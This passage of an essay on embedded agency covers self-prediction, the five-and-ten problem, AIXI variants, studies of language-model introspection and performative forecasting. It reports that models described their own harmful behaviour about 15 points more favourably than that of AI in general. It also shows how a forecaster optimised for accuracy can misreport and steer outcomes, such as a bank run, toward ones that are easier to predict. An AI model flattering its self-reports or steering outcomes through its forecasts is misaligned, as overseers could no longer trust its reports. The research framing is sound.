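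2. If *G* is provable, then *G* is true. So if *H* is provable, *G* is true.
3. That conclusion is *H* itself, so we have now proved *H*.
4. So *H* is provable, and by step 2, *G* is true. We have proved *G*.

In the five-and-ten problem, the program's reasoning about *G* established exactly what the theorem needs. So there is a proof of *G*, the search finds it if it runs for long enough, and the program takes the 5. (Because the search has a time limit, a strict version of the argument uses a form of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.)

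Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. It contains no mistake, since *G* is true of a program that takes the 5. More computation doesn't help the program, and experience doesn't either, since the program never takes the 10 and so never observes the result.

They admit they cheated slightly by making 10 the default. A program that looks for any proof about what taking each bill leads to, starting with the shortest, will take the 10 here because the genuine proof is very short. But if we make the world's code more complicated without changing what it pays, the spurious proof can become the shorter one.

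### Could the program have taken the 10?

Taking the 10 remains an option throughout. McCarthy and Hayes's test shows this: if we cut the wire between the two programs and send the world a 10, the program gets 10. The program's knowledge of itself has led it to prove "if I take the 10, I get 0", which is true in the logician's sense of "if" but false in the sense that matters for choosing.

Demski and Garrabrant argue that the wire-cutting test is hard to build into the program because the cut is easy only from outside. When we describe the problem, we have already divided the universe into an agent and a world with a hole where the agent goes. An agent inside the world has to find that division for itself, and it may not be obvious where to cut if the world also contains copies of the agent or predictions of what it will do.

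People somehow manage this choice. Someone who knows she will take the 10 may make the odd prediction that she would have to be blind to take the 5, but she still takes the 10. Demski and Garrabrant think the example shows that nobody has a good theory of what an agent is doing when it considers an action it won't take. They aren't predicting that intelligent machines will fail at this.

Probabilities run into a similar problem. The probability of being paid 10 given that the agent takes the 10 is

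P(paid 10 and takes 10) / P(takes 10)

and if the agent is certain that it will take the 5, this is 0/0, which has no value. Levi's weak thesis, that someone choosing can't be certain which option they will take, is a requirement of the arithmetic here.

### Doing what you have proved you won't do

The usual fix adds a rule at the start of the program. For each bill, the program searches for a proof that it won't take that bill, and if it finds one, it takes that bill immediately. People who work on these problems call this "playing chicken with the universe."

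Suppose the patched program found a proof of *G*. It is easy to prove from the world's code that "if *Agent* = 10 then *World* = 10". The world can't pay both 0 and 10, so the two sentences imply that the program doesn't take the 10. But under the new rule, proving this would make the program take the 10, so its proof system would have proved something false. If the system proves only truths, then, the program can't find a proof of *G*, as long as the new search is at least slightly longer than the old one. It finds only the genuine proof and takes the 10.

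The rule limits what the program can know about itself. We can predict that the patched program will take the 10 because we assume its proof system is reliable, but the program can't prove the same thing in time to use it. The rule is also dangerous if that assumption is wrong. If a planner had an error in its description of its own code and "proved" that it would never demolish the levee, the rule would make it demolish the levee.

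A gentler version for agents that use probabilities is epsilon-exploration, in which the agent takes each action with some small probability and must not be able to foresee when. Demski and Garrabrant suggest implementing this with a rule that makes the agent take a different action if it is too sure of the one it will take. An agent that picks the $5 note one time in a hundred earns $9.95 on average instead of $10. That is a small loss, but exploring in this way could be ruinous if the agent controlled levees.

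An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from random experiments. Demski and Garrabrant imagine such an agent applying to be a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. If the agent steals only as a rare random experiment, the theft might go unpunished because the interviewer couldn't have predicted it. But if the agent concluded from this that stealing pays and made a habit of it, the interviewer could predict the thefts and wouldn't hire it.

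### Can a program find out what it will do before it does it?

If a program tries to predict itself by running an exact copy of itself, the copy will also begin by running a copy, and so on without end.

Predicting a program's output by reading its code can't always work either. Nayakar and Srikanth (2012), in *Uncomputability and free will*, adapt Alan Turing's argument about the halting problem. Suppose a predictor could determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will output 0 or 1. We could then write a contrary program that takes the code of any program *p*, uses the predictor to find what *p* outputs when given its own code, and outputs the opposite. Now suppose the contrary program receives its own code. It outputs 1 if the predictor returns 0, and 0 if the predictor returns 1. So the predictor must either be wrong or never return an answer.

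Nayakar and Srikanth think that free will is something uncomputable and "extra-physical" that defeats prediction in this way. Their argument doesn't support that, because the contrary program would be a few ordinary lines of code added to the predictor, with nothing extra-physical about it.

No method can predict every program correctly and always finish before the program does. If one could, the contrary program could use it to predict its own next action and then do the opposite.

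A program can learn many particular facts about its next action before it finishes deliberating. Suppose the first line of the levee planner's code opens the sluice whenever the river is above the flood mark, and that otherwise the planner compares a million plans, spending a second on each. It can tell what it will do in a flood by reading that one line. If its code excludes plans that exceed its budget, it can also prove at once that it won't choose one. But it may have no better way to learn which of the remaining plans it will choose than to spend the eleven and a half days comparing them. In that case, contrary to the argument about self-knowledge, it won't know its choice before it deliberates.

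### Joint AIXI

In two theoretical papers from 2025, researchers try to model AIXI as part of its world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, examine the most direct approach, joint AIXI. Ordinary AIXI takes its actions as given and predicts only percepts, while joint AIXI predicts the whole sequence of actions and percepts with a single set of weighted programs. When joint AIXI considers an action, it gives more weight to the programs that had predicted that action, so it treats its own actions as evidence about what kind of world it is in.

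Joint AIXI's choices are harder to compute than anything its programs can produce. None of its hypotheses describes the true history, because that history includes those choices. Wyeth and Hutter found no useful guarantee about the agent's actions, so they treat the actions as if an adversary had picked them.

Wyeth and Hutter then consider almost the simplest environment possible, in which the agent receives a reward of 1 if it outputs 1 and a reward of 0 if it outputs 0. They show that for some infinite sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never learns this pattern reliably, and keeps returning to probabilities well short of 1 for the correct reward. These probabilities multiply. If the predictor gave the correct reward a probability of 0.9 on a hundred occasions, it would give the whole run of rewards a probability of less than 0.00003, and over an unlimited run the figure falls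 to zero. Ordinary AIXI's predictor, which doesn't model the actions, doesn't have this problem here.

The probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, because some of the programs stop without producing anything more. A small fix is to rescale them so that they add up to 1, for example from 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.75 and 0.25. The predictor then eventually learns any deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions are. Nobody has shown that it also learns environments that involve chance.

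Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that the negative result is weaker than it may sound. An adversary chose the actions in the theorem, and joint AIXI might never choose them itself. Whether joint AIXI would behave well in reasonable environments is still an open question.

They prefer an approach that uses *reflective oracles*, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed in 2015. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about the probable outputs of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. It handles the contrary program by answering at random in borderline cases. Suppose a program asks whether it is more than 50 per cent likely to output 1, and does the opposite of what the answer suggests. If the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 50 per cent, so neither answer counts as wrong.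 Wyeth and Hutter say the main limitation is that agents built this way still need unlimited computing power.

### Agents that are uncertain about themselves

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, also have their agents predict actions and percepts together. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that describes how both the agent and everything around it behave. After each percept and each of its own actions, the agent updates its beliefs about which universe it is in.

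In the simplest case, where every universe is deterministic, the value of an action *a* after a history *h* is

*Q(h,a)* = Σ *w*(universe | *h,a*) × *Q*(universe)

where *w* is the weight of a universe once the agent assumes that it takes *a*, and *Q*(universe) is the reward to come in that universe. Suppose the levee planner has two universes left. In one it raises the levee, which is worth 10, and in the other it moves the houses, which is worth 9. From its past behaviour, it thinks it is 95 per cent likely to move the houses. To evaluate raising the levee, it assumes that it raises it. That rules out the second universe and leaves a value of 10. Moving the houses comes out at 9 in the same way, so the planner raises the levee, although it had thought this only 5 per cent likely.

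The planner's forecast of its own action doesn't affect the comparison, as Joyce said of a human decision-maker. Each universe contains a fixed course of action, and the planner acts as if choosing which universe to be in.

The framework needs two assumptions. The first, a *grain of uncertainty*, is that the agent gives every possible history a probability above zero, which prevents the 0/0 of the five-and-ten problem. The second, a *grain of truth*, is that the agent gives positive weight to the universe it is in, including its own actual behaviour.

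If the agent has a grain of truth, then with probability 1 its predictions of the entire future, including itself and any other agents in the universe, converge on the true probabilities. If the others also have a grain of truth, their predictions of each other become consistent. The total error is also limited. For example, an agent that starts by giving the true universe a weight of 1 in 1,000 will lose, on average, no more than about 10 bits of predictive accuracy over its whole existence.

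The grain of truth is hard to guarantee. Imagine two agents, each with a list of the ways the other might behave. What the first agent does depends on its list, and may not appear on the second agent's list. If we add it, the second agent's beliefs change, and so may its behaviour, which then has to go on the first agent's list, and so on. What is needed is a list that already contains the agents who use it. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such a predictor exists, and that it can cover every computable universe. They call it the Reflective Universal Inductor, and offer it as an alternative to reflective oracles. (They also show that their agents settle into a new kind of equilibrium, in which an agent playing against its exact copy may cooperate.)

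These results are about ideal agents, and accurate prediction doesn't guarantee good decisions. Meulemans and colleagues describe an agent convinced that any departure from its routine will lead to catastrophe. It never departs from the routine, so it never finds out that it is wrong, even though it perfectly predicts what actually happens. They raise this problem for agents that don't model themselves, but the convergence theorem doesn't remove it for agents that do.

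The grain of uncertainty also doesn't completely solve the five-and-ten problem. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The agent expects going right to be disastrous, because it would go right only if it were malfunctioning. Since the probability of going right is above zero, the agent can calculate what would follow, but the answer is useless for deciding where to walk.

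### How well do language models predict themselves?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, let us test self-prediction on real machines. A language model can't run itself, so it has to estimate what it would output. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) contrasts this with Turing's universal machine, which can simulate any machine, including itself.

In 2024, Binder and colleagues ran the experiment that most later work responds to. They fine-tuned a model (trained it further) to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model to predict the first from the same record of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted itself better than the second model did. They took this as evidence of *privileged access*, meaning information a model has about itself that an outside observer with the same record wouldn't have.

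*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objected that the two models may differ in other ways that explain the result. In its tests, which involved no fine-tuning, a model's answers about language matched the probabilities it gave to sentences and words no better than they matched those of a nearly identical model. According to the summary in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the argument is that models predict similar models better, and every model is most similar to itself.

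Prompting a model to predict itself hasn't helped much. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), a model estimated the price of a house and then had to name a small change to the house's details that would change its estimate. DeepSeek-R1 70B's changes worked 21.44 per cent of the time, and 23.34 per cent when it was told to predict its response to each proposed change before answering. The paper suggests this is because ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation.

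More recent results are mixed. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), one model predicted another's behaviour using an explanation of one of the second model's answers. In every family of models tested, the explanation helped more if it came from the model that gave the answer than if it came from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reviews an experiment in which researchers trained models to make choices using randomly set weights for different attributes, then asked the models how much each attribute mattered. The correlations between the reported and actual weights were 0.54 and 0.50 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship), compared with 0.10 and −0.01 for models without the training. But the trained models may have retrieved a fact about the weights stored during training, rather than observed how they were choosing.

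On the other side, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the design of the 2024 experiment with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each model was trained on data about itself and on data about the other. Training improved the predictions considerably, but each model became as accurate at predicting the other as the other was at predicting itself.

The broadest test so far is by Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*. They measured how 12 models behaved in nine sets of tests, covering things such as bias, lying under pressure and breaking rules while using tools. In the test of sycophancy, for instance, they recorded how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected, in each of many academic subjects. They then asked the model to predict its own rates, and compared this with its answers to the same question about capable AI agents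 in general. These are the average correlations with the model's actual behaviour:

| What the model had to go on | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Asking a model about itself gave slightly worse predictions of its behavior than asking it about AI in general. The average of the other models' answers about themselves predicted the model's behavior better than its own answers did, with a score of 0.35. The average of the other models' actual behavior scored 0.53. The newest and largest models in the study, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were no better at describing themselves in particular.

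The one consistent effect of the first-person question was that models described themselves more favourably. They gave rates of harmful behaviour that were 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

These low scores would mean little if all the models behaved alike, because there would be no individual differences to predict. The models did behave almost alike on tests of general knowledge, but on some tests of rule-following with tools, almost all of the reliable variation was specific to the model. However, the models received only the start of each task in those tool tests, so their low scores may reflect difficulty predicting the course of a long interaction rather than a lack of self-knowledge. The result is therefore clearest on the single-question tests.

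*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. That is fair, although the positive results mostly come from narrow tasks or special training. Blandfort and Pawar tested the situation of a developer who asks an ordinary model what it would do.

Researchers also fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the behaviour they had been trained on, but the improvement didn't carry over broadly to other behaviours. The training also changed how the models behaved, so their new self-descriptions were partly about how they had behaved before it.

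## A forecaster that must announce its forecast

A forecast can change the event it predicts. If economists predict high inflation, people may hurry to buy things before their savings lose value, and the extra spending pushes prices up. The programs in the previous section ran into trouble when their actions depended on their own predictions. A forecaster can run into the same trouble when it predicts the actions of people who hear its forecast.

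Suppose the forecaster announces that an event has probability *p*, and let the response function *g(p)* be the true probability once people have heard the forecast. A forecast is self-consistent if *g(p)* = *p*, meaning it remains accurate after it is announced. If the forecaster's only goal is to announce an accurate probability, its options are the self-consistent forecasts, and the shape of *g* determines how many there are.

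Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, gives the example of an election in which a confident forecast keeps the favourite's supporters at home. Let *r* be the favourite's chance of winning if nobody publishes a forecast. Chan's response function is

*g(p)* = 0.5*w* + *r*(1 − *w*), where *w* = 4(*p* − 0.5)²

The weight *w* is 0 for a forecast of 50 per cent and rises to 1 for a forecast of certain victory or certain defeat, so confident forecasts pull the race closer to even. If *r* is 90 per cent, the results look like this:

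| Announced chance of winning | True chance after the announcement |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 64.4% | 86.7% |
| 77.7% | 77.7% |
| 90% | 64.4% |

If the forecaster announces the original 90 per cent, the announcement makes the forecast wrong. Announcing 64.4 per cent instead is also wrong, because the favourite's supporters then turn out after all. The forecaster could announce any number, but only 77.7 per cent would be accurate.

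### Why there is usually an accurate forecast

In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, asked whether publishing a forecast of people's behaviour must make the forecast wrong. They showed that an accurate public forecast exists if people's response is continuous, meaning a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

For a single probability, you can see why by drawing a graph of *g* and the diagonal line where the true probability equals the announced one. At *p* = 0, the true probability can't be less than 0, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal. At *p* = 1, it can't be more than 1, so the curve ends on or below the diagonal. If the curve is unbroken, it must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and any point where it does is a self-consistent forecast. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld,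 Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) notes that a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer gives the same result for any finite number of outcomes.

There is exactly one self-consistent forecast if *g* always dampens changes, so that moving the forecast by 10 points moves the true probability by, say, no more than 9. The forecaster can then find it by starting anywhere, working out the true probability that would result, trying that as the forecast, and repeating. (Damping isn't essential. In the election, forecasts above about 81 per cent have a stronger effect than this, but there is still only one accurate forecast.)

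None of this helps a forecaster who doesn't know how people will respond. But it does mean that publicity alone doesn't make prediction impossible.

### A device that does the opposite

The argument fails if *g* can jump. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a counterpredictive device, a machine built to do the opposite of whatever it is told it will do. The example is a box with a red light and a green light. If you feed the box a prediction of which light it will flash, it flashes the other one.

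If the forecaster has to name a colour, any answer it gives will be wrong. Letting it announce a probability instead doesn't help if the box flashes green whenever the announced probability of green is below 0.5, and red otherwise. The true probability of green then drops from 1 to 0 when the announced probability reaches 0.5, so the two are never equal.

The box needs that sharp cut-off to make every forecast wrong. Suppose it reads the forecast through a slightly noisy sensor, so that the chance of a green flash falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the forecast rises from 0.49 to 0.51. A forecast of 0.5 is then accurate, because the chance of green is also 0.5, but it is useless to anyone who wants to know which light will come on.

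In a deterministic world, Laplace's intelligence should be able to predict what the box will do, but if it has to reveal its prediction to the box, the prediction will be wrong. Michael Scriven set out this paradox of predictability in 1965 with the example of people who want to frustrate predictions about themselves, and concluded that human behaviour is essentially unpredictable.

Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, reduce the paradox to two equations. A predictor must print 0 or 1 on a slip of paper to predict how someone will vote in a referendum. If *P* is the prediction and *A* is the vote, the predictor succeeds only when *P* = *A*. But the voter reads the slip and always does the opposite, so *A* = not-*P*. Together these equations require *P* = not-*P*, which has no solution. The voter could also be a machine, so the paradox isn't evidence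 of anything special about people.

More information wouldn't help the predictor. Rummens and Cuypers imagine that it prints 0 by default whenever it can't find a solution. Everyone who knows this, including the predictor, can work out that the voter will choose 1. But the predictor still can't announce this accurately, because if it printed 1, the voter would choose 0.

### What stops the predictor?

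Philosophers have disagreed about what the paradox shows. David Lewis and Richardson responded to Scriven in 1966. According to Rummens and Cuypers, they were among several writers who thought the outcome depended on how fast the predictor and the voter could calculate. The predictor might secretly revise its prediction, the voter might work out the revision and change her mind, and so on until one ran out of time.

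Rummens and Cuypers require the predictor to print the slip at a fixed time, early enough for the voter to read it. Without this rule, the predictor could beat a slow voter by waiting until she could no longer react, which would hardly count as prediction.

Their own explanation is that the prediction is itself part of the world the predictor is trying to predict. In a deterministic world, the past and the laws of nature already fix both what the predictor prints and how the voter votes. The prediction is correct only if the two match, and nothing guarantees that they will. An observer outside the universe can foresee that the predictor will print 0 and the voter will choose 1, because nothing inside can react to the observer's predictions. Determinism therefore implies that an outsider could predict everything, but not that any agent inside the universe could.

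An embedded agent can still predict many things. An astronomer can forecast Jupiter's position because the calculations have no noticeable effect on the planet's orbit. If the voter were a fatalist who always did what the slip predicted, either prediction would come true. The book of predictions in Goldman's story could also exist, but each prediction the man reads would have to come true even though he has read it. Rummens and Cuypers think such a book would be a freakish coincidence.

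Ismael agrees that the prediction interferes with what it predicts. Every chain of causes leading from the past to the flash passes through the prediction, so a predictor would first have to predict its own prediction. She adds that determinism doesn't guarantee that a predictor could exist inside the world, because nobody inside the world can have all the information that fixes the future. Something the predictor hasn't observed might always affect the box, and according to relativity, some influences that reach the box before it flashes can't have reached the predictor when it made its prediction.

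Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, objects that the predictor doesn't need to *know* all this, since it could guess. In his example, a researcher named Avi guesses the laws of nature and the complete state of the world at some past time. Her colleague Trey plans to calculate from her guess which light a counterpredictive device will flash, and then feed the answer to the device. If he calculates correctly and the device works, Avi's guess must be wrong, however often she revises it. This is strange if she is guessing about facts settled long ago, and limits on what she can know don't explain it.

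Dorst thinks we can explain it if we accept a Humean view of laws, named after the philosopher David Hume. On this view, the laws of nature only summarise everything that ever happens and don't make any of it happen. The laws must therefore also summarise what Trey's device does, so the device helps to make Avi's guess about them false. Dorst compares Avi to someone who must guess which melody a pianist is playing by striking a note on the same piano, which makes that note part of the melody. Ismael had proposed a Humean solution in 2016, before she adopted the one based on missing information.

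Dorst accepts that the Humean solution works only if the future doesn't exist yet, since otherwise the complete summary would already be there for Avi to guess. That view of time is hard to reconcile with relativity.

An answer that assumes less may be available. Dorst reports that Victor Gijsbers, in a 2021 paper, thought the paradox's resemblance to Turing's proof about the halting problem was relevant to solving it. We don't need a theory of the laws of nature to explain why the contrary program in the previous section defeats every predictor. Avi's situation is similar. In a deterministic world, her guess is a product of the past she is guessing about. If she had guessed differently, the past or the laws would have been different too, and because of Trey's device, the new guess would have been false of that world as well. No guess she could make correctly describes a world that contains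 both that guess and what Trey does with it. So she, too, has no self-consistent forecast, whether laws govern events or summarise them.

Dorst would probably say that this only restates the impossibility. He admits that we don't strictly need an explanation, but argues that we should prefer a view that provides one. That preference seems too weak a reason to accept a theory of time, though this is a matter of judgement.

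### Sealed predictions

The predictor's problem disappears if it can keep its prediction secret. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, among others, has imagined a predictor that seals its prediction in an envelope until the person has acted. Whatever the predictor writes, the person behaves the same way, so *g* is a flat line. A flat line crosses the diagonal exactly once, so there is always one accurate forecast. We can check the prediction by opening the envelope after the referendum, when the voter can no longer react to it.

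A person can deliberately falsify a sealed prediction if they can reproduce the calculation behind it. In Scriven's version of the paradox, the person has the same information as the predictor, works out the prediction without being told it, and does the opposite.

Sealing the envelope changes whether the predictor can be right, but we can't judge from this whether the voter is free, just as we couldn't with the chess program. Rummens and Cuypers imagine someone predicting that you will help your neighbour repair a shed tomorrow. You hear the prediction, see no reason not to help, and do so. The prediction comes true because it suits your character and your reasons. They suggest that even in a deterministic world people have "take-it-or-leave-it control" over the predictions they hear, since they can go along with them or defy them.

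### Being shown a proof of your own decision

In *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do*, Vladimir Nesov argues that you can defy even a formal proof of what you are going to do. He imagines a superintelligence showing you such a proof, which you can check for yourself. In his view, if you ignore it and do something else, there is no real situation in which you received a valid proof, so your decision controls which proofs there can be. The proof could be the *reason* for your action only if you were the kind of person who defers to proofs about yourself, and he thinks "that's no way to live".

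One commenter replied that a superintelligence could look for a proof that works. It would need to find a proof *P* of the statement "if you see *P*, you will do what *P* predicts". This amounts to looking for a self-consistent forecast, and whether there is one depends on how you respond to proofs. Suppose that the levee planner will either raise the levee, which is the better plan, or move the houses:

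| How the planner responds to proofs | Sees "you will raise the levee" | Sees "you will move the houses" | Predictions that could be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores them and takes the best plan | Raises levee | Raises levee | Levee |
| Does the opposite | Moves houses | Raises levee | None |
| Does as predicted | Raises levee | Moves houses | Both |

Nesov is right that a proof needn't take the decision away from the planner. A planner that ignores proofs may receive a correct one, but it raises the levee because that is the better plan, which is also why the proof is correct. The obedient planner, however, has given up its decision, because whoever selects the proof also selects the plan.

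Other commenters objected that a superintelligence could control people without showing them any proof. If it wanted you to meet a suitable partner, it could arrange for someone's car to bump into yours at the right moment. Nesov replied that under strong enough manipulation you are no longer present, so the resulting decisions aren't yours. That might be true of someone whose mind has been rewritten, but it is hard to believe of someone who has had a minor car accident. His argument shows that you can resist an announced prediction, but this doesn't protect you from influences you don't recognise.

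### A bank run with three accurate forecasts

A bank can be sound and still fail if enough depositors try to withdraw their money at once. Each depositor is safe as long as the others stay calm, so a forecast of a run can cause one. Suppose the response function is as follows:

- If the announced probability of a run is 0.2 or less, the true probability is 0.05.
- Between 0.2 and 0.8, the true probability rises in a straight line from 0.05 to 0.95.
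- If the announced probability is 0.8 or more, the true probability is 0.95.

This curve crosses the diagonal three times, at 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95. All three forecasts would be accurate if the forecaster announced them.

To compare them, we can score each forecast by its squared error, the square of the difference between the announced probability and the result, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0. With a forecast of 0.05, there is a 5 per cent chance of an error of 0.95² and a 95 per cent chance of an error of 0.05². Lower scores are better:

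| Forecast | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0475 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5² + 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95² = 0.0475 |

No other forecast scores better than 0.0475. So a forecaster that cares only about this score has two equally good options, and in one of them the bank almost certainly fails. Even perfect knowledge of the depositors doesn't determine which one it should announce. It will announce 0.05 if it also cares about the depositors. Otherwise it has to pick one, and its choice determines what happens to the bank. Staying silent may not avoid this, because depositors who expect a forecast will respond to its absence.

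A small difference in predictability can break the tie in favour of the worse outcome. Suppose a panic is slightly more reliable, so that the true probability rises to 0.97 instead of 0.95. The gloomy forecast of 0.97 then has an expected squared error of only 0.0291, compared with 0.0475 for the reassuring one. A forecaster optimised only for accuracy would predict the run and thereby cause it, because the bank's failure is a little easier to predict than its survival. Evan Hubinger and colleagues warned in their 2023 paper *Conditioning Predictive Models* that a powerful predictor with several self-fulfilling forecasts available may favour futures that are easy to predict, even though nobody gave it a goal concerning the future.

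In the extreme case, every forecast is self-consistent. Ismael imagines asking an oracle, "What is the answer to the question that is about to be displayed?" Whatever it displays will be true. Its knowledge doesn't limit its answer, so if the answer affects anything else, the oracle can choose the one whose effects it prefers.

She thinks our own decisions are like this. If you ask yourself what you will decide, any answer you settle on will be correct, because settling on it is deciding. Other people need evidence to know what you will decide, but you can know by making up your mind. That is how the teacher who had decided to fail his student knew what he would do.

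### Paying a forecaster to be honest

People who hire a forecaster usually want it to announce what it believes. They can encourage this with a scoring rule, which rewards the forecaster based on the probability it announced and what then happened. A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if the forecaster can expect the highest reward only by announcing its true belief.

Squared error works this way when the forecast has no effect on the event. If the true probability is *q* and the forecaster announces *p*, the expected squared error is

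(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The forecaster can reduce the first part to zero by announcing *q*, but it can't change the second part, which measures how uncertain the event is. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), most work on scoring rules still assumes that forecasts have no effect on events. McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956.

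A forecaster whose announcements do affect the event has another way to improve its score. It can make the event more certain, which reduces the second part, and accept a small error in the first. Suppose that a charity appeal has a 70 per cent chance of reaching its target, and that raising the forecast by four points raises that chance by one point:

| Announced chance | True chance | Expected squared error |
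|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.210 |
| 0.80 | 0.725 | 0.205 |
| 0.90 | 0.750 | 0.210 |

The only forecast that stays accurate once announced is 0.70, but the forecaster does best by announcing 0.80. Announcing 0.80 instead of 0.70 raises the actual chance of success from 0.70 to 0.725, so the forecast is 7.5 points too high. The forecaster still benefits because success is easier to predict when it is more likely.

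Oesterheld and colleagues derive a general condition for the forecast that scores best. For squared error and two outcomes, it says that unless the best forecast is 0 or 1,

*p* − *g(p)* = (slope of *g* at *p*) × (*p* − 0.5)

The left-hand side is the amount by which the forecaster misreports. It is zero only if the forecast is 0.5 or if *g* is flat at that point, so that a small change in the forecast has no effect. The forecaster in the bank example was honest only because the depositors' response was flat at both 0.05 and 0.95. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such cases are exceptional. If we draw a smooth response function at random, under fairly mild assumptions no smooth, strictly proper rule makes a self-consistent forecast the best one, except possibly a forecast that gives some outcome zero probability.

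Their own bank-run example has self-consistent forecasts at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, but *g* isn't flat at any of them. The forecaster minimizes its expected squared error by announcing that a run is certain, which makes the true probability about 0.946. So the forecast with the best expected score helps cause a run and also overstates its probability.

### Two outcomes and three

Oesterheld and colleagues show that a better scoring rule can solve this for events with two outcomes, if we know a limit on how steep the response function is. Their rule's rewards grow exponentially with the announced probability. By making the growth fast enough, we can keep the forecaster's error as small as we like.

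A serious drawback of the rule is that its stakes vary enormously. Accuracy might be worth millions of dollars to an expert when the probability is near two thirds, but only a few cents when it is near one half. A machine trained with the rule might therefore learn to be accurate only where the stakes are high. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that keeps the errors this small has the same drawback.

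The rule also doesn't remove the forecaster's preference between futures. If several forecasts are self-consistent, a strictly proper rule never gives the best score to one that lies between two others. With the exponential rule, the highest probability scores best, so the forecaster would announce a 0.95 chance of a bank run. If rewards instead grew with the probability of *no* run, it would announce 0.05. Whoever wrote the rule would therefore have decided, perhaps without realising it, whether a run was likely.

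With three outcomes, even this much control over the errors is impossible. Suppose the forecaster must give probabilities for no run, a small run and a collapse. Each possible forecast is a point on a triangle, and the height of the ground at that point represents the reward for an honest forecast there. A forecaster seeking a higher reward has an incentive to move the truth uphill. With two outcomes, the forecasts lie along a line, and a suitable rule can penalize every misreport along it enough to outweigh the gain. On a triangle, the forecaster can also misreport sideways, along a contour where the height stays the same. It loses very little reward by doing so, and some response functions move the truth uphill whenever the forecast moves sideways. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this can happen under every proper rule. For weak responses, the tightest bound on the error that a rule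 can guarantee shrinks only in proportion to the strength of the response.

### How large are the errors?

With two outcomes, squared-error scoring and a straight-line response function whose slope is one half or less, the gap between the forecast and the true probability can, at worst, come close to half the slope. For a slope of one half, that is nearly 25 percentage points. For example, if the self-consistent forecast is 0.51, the forecaster scores best by announcing a probability of 1, even though the true probability is then only 0.755.

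The logarithmic rule does better. It rewards the forecaster according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The forecaster's worst error under this rule is about 22 percentage points multiplied by the slope, or 11 points for a slope of one half. Developers use a version of this rule to train language models to predict text.

Oesterheld and colleagues also tested squared error on 948 random linear response functions with five outcomes. The straight-line distance between the announced probabilities and the true ones averaged 0.10, about what you get by moving 7 percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. In a quarter of cases, it was about 0.14 or more. These are toy models, and we don't know how strongly real audiences would respond to a superintelligent forecaster. But the errors are too large to ignore if people rely on the forecasts to make decisions.

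### Removing the incentive to steer

Chan suggests paying the forecaster a fixed fee and fining it when an audit finds that it misreported. In the charity example, if we keep the squared-error reward and add an expected fine of half the squared exaggeration, the best announcement falls from 0.80 to 0.75. No fine proportional to the squared exaggeration can bring it down to 0.70, because the fine for a very small exaggeration is almost zero. With a fixed fee instead of the squared-error reward, the forecaster gains nothing from a more predictable outcome. Only the fine depends on its announcement, so it announces 0.70. However, the auditor needs an independent estimate of the correct probability. Chan admits that this may be hard to obtain, and that nobody knows how to impose such a fine on an algorithm.

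Another approach is to train a forecaster without rewarding it for its influence. It announces a forecast, observes how often the event then happens, announces that frequency next time, and repeats the process. If the forecasts stop changing, the final one is self-consistent. Oesterheld and colleagues think a system trained this way could be safer, because it would be honest and wouldn't select among futures to improve its score. They find that prediction markets also come close to self-consistent forecasts if each trader has only a small share of the market.

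In the original bank example, the forecaster's first guess determines which self-consistent forecast the process reaches. If it starts at 0.52, it will observe a true probability of 0.53, then 0.545, and will reach 0.95 on the eighth revision. If it starts at 0.48, it will reach 0.05 just as quickly. The forecaster is no longer choosing between these outcomes, but a four-point difference in its first guess still determines whether the bank survives.

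Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke suggested asking an AI system to predict a world that its answer can't influence, which makes the answer a sealed prediction. In the election example, the system would give the favourite a 90 per cent chance, which is correct only if no forecast is published.

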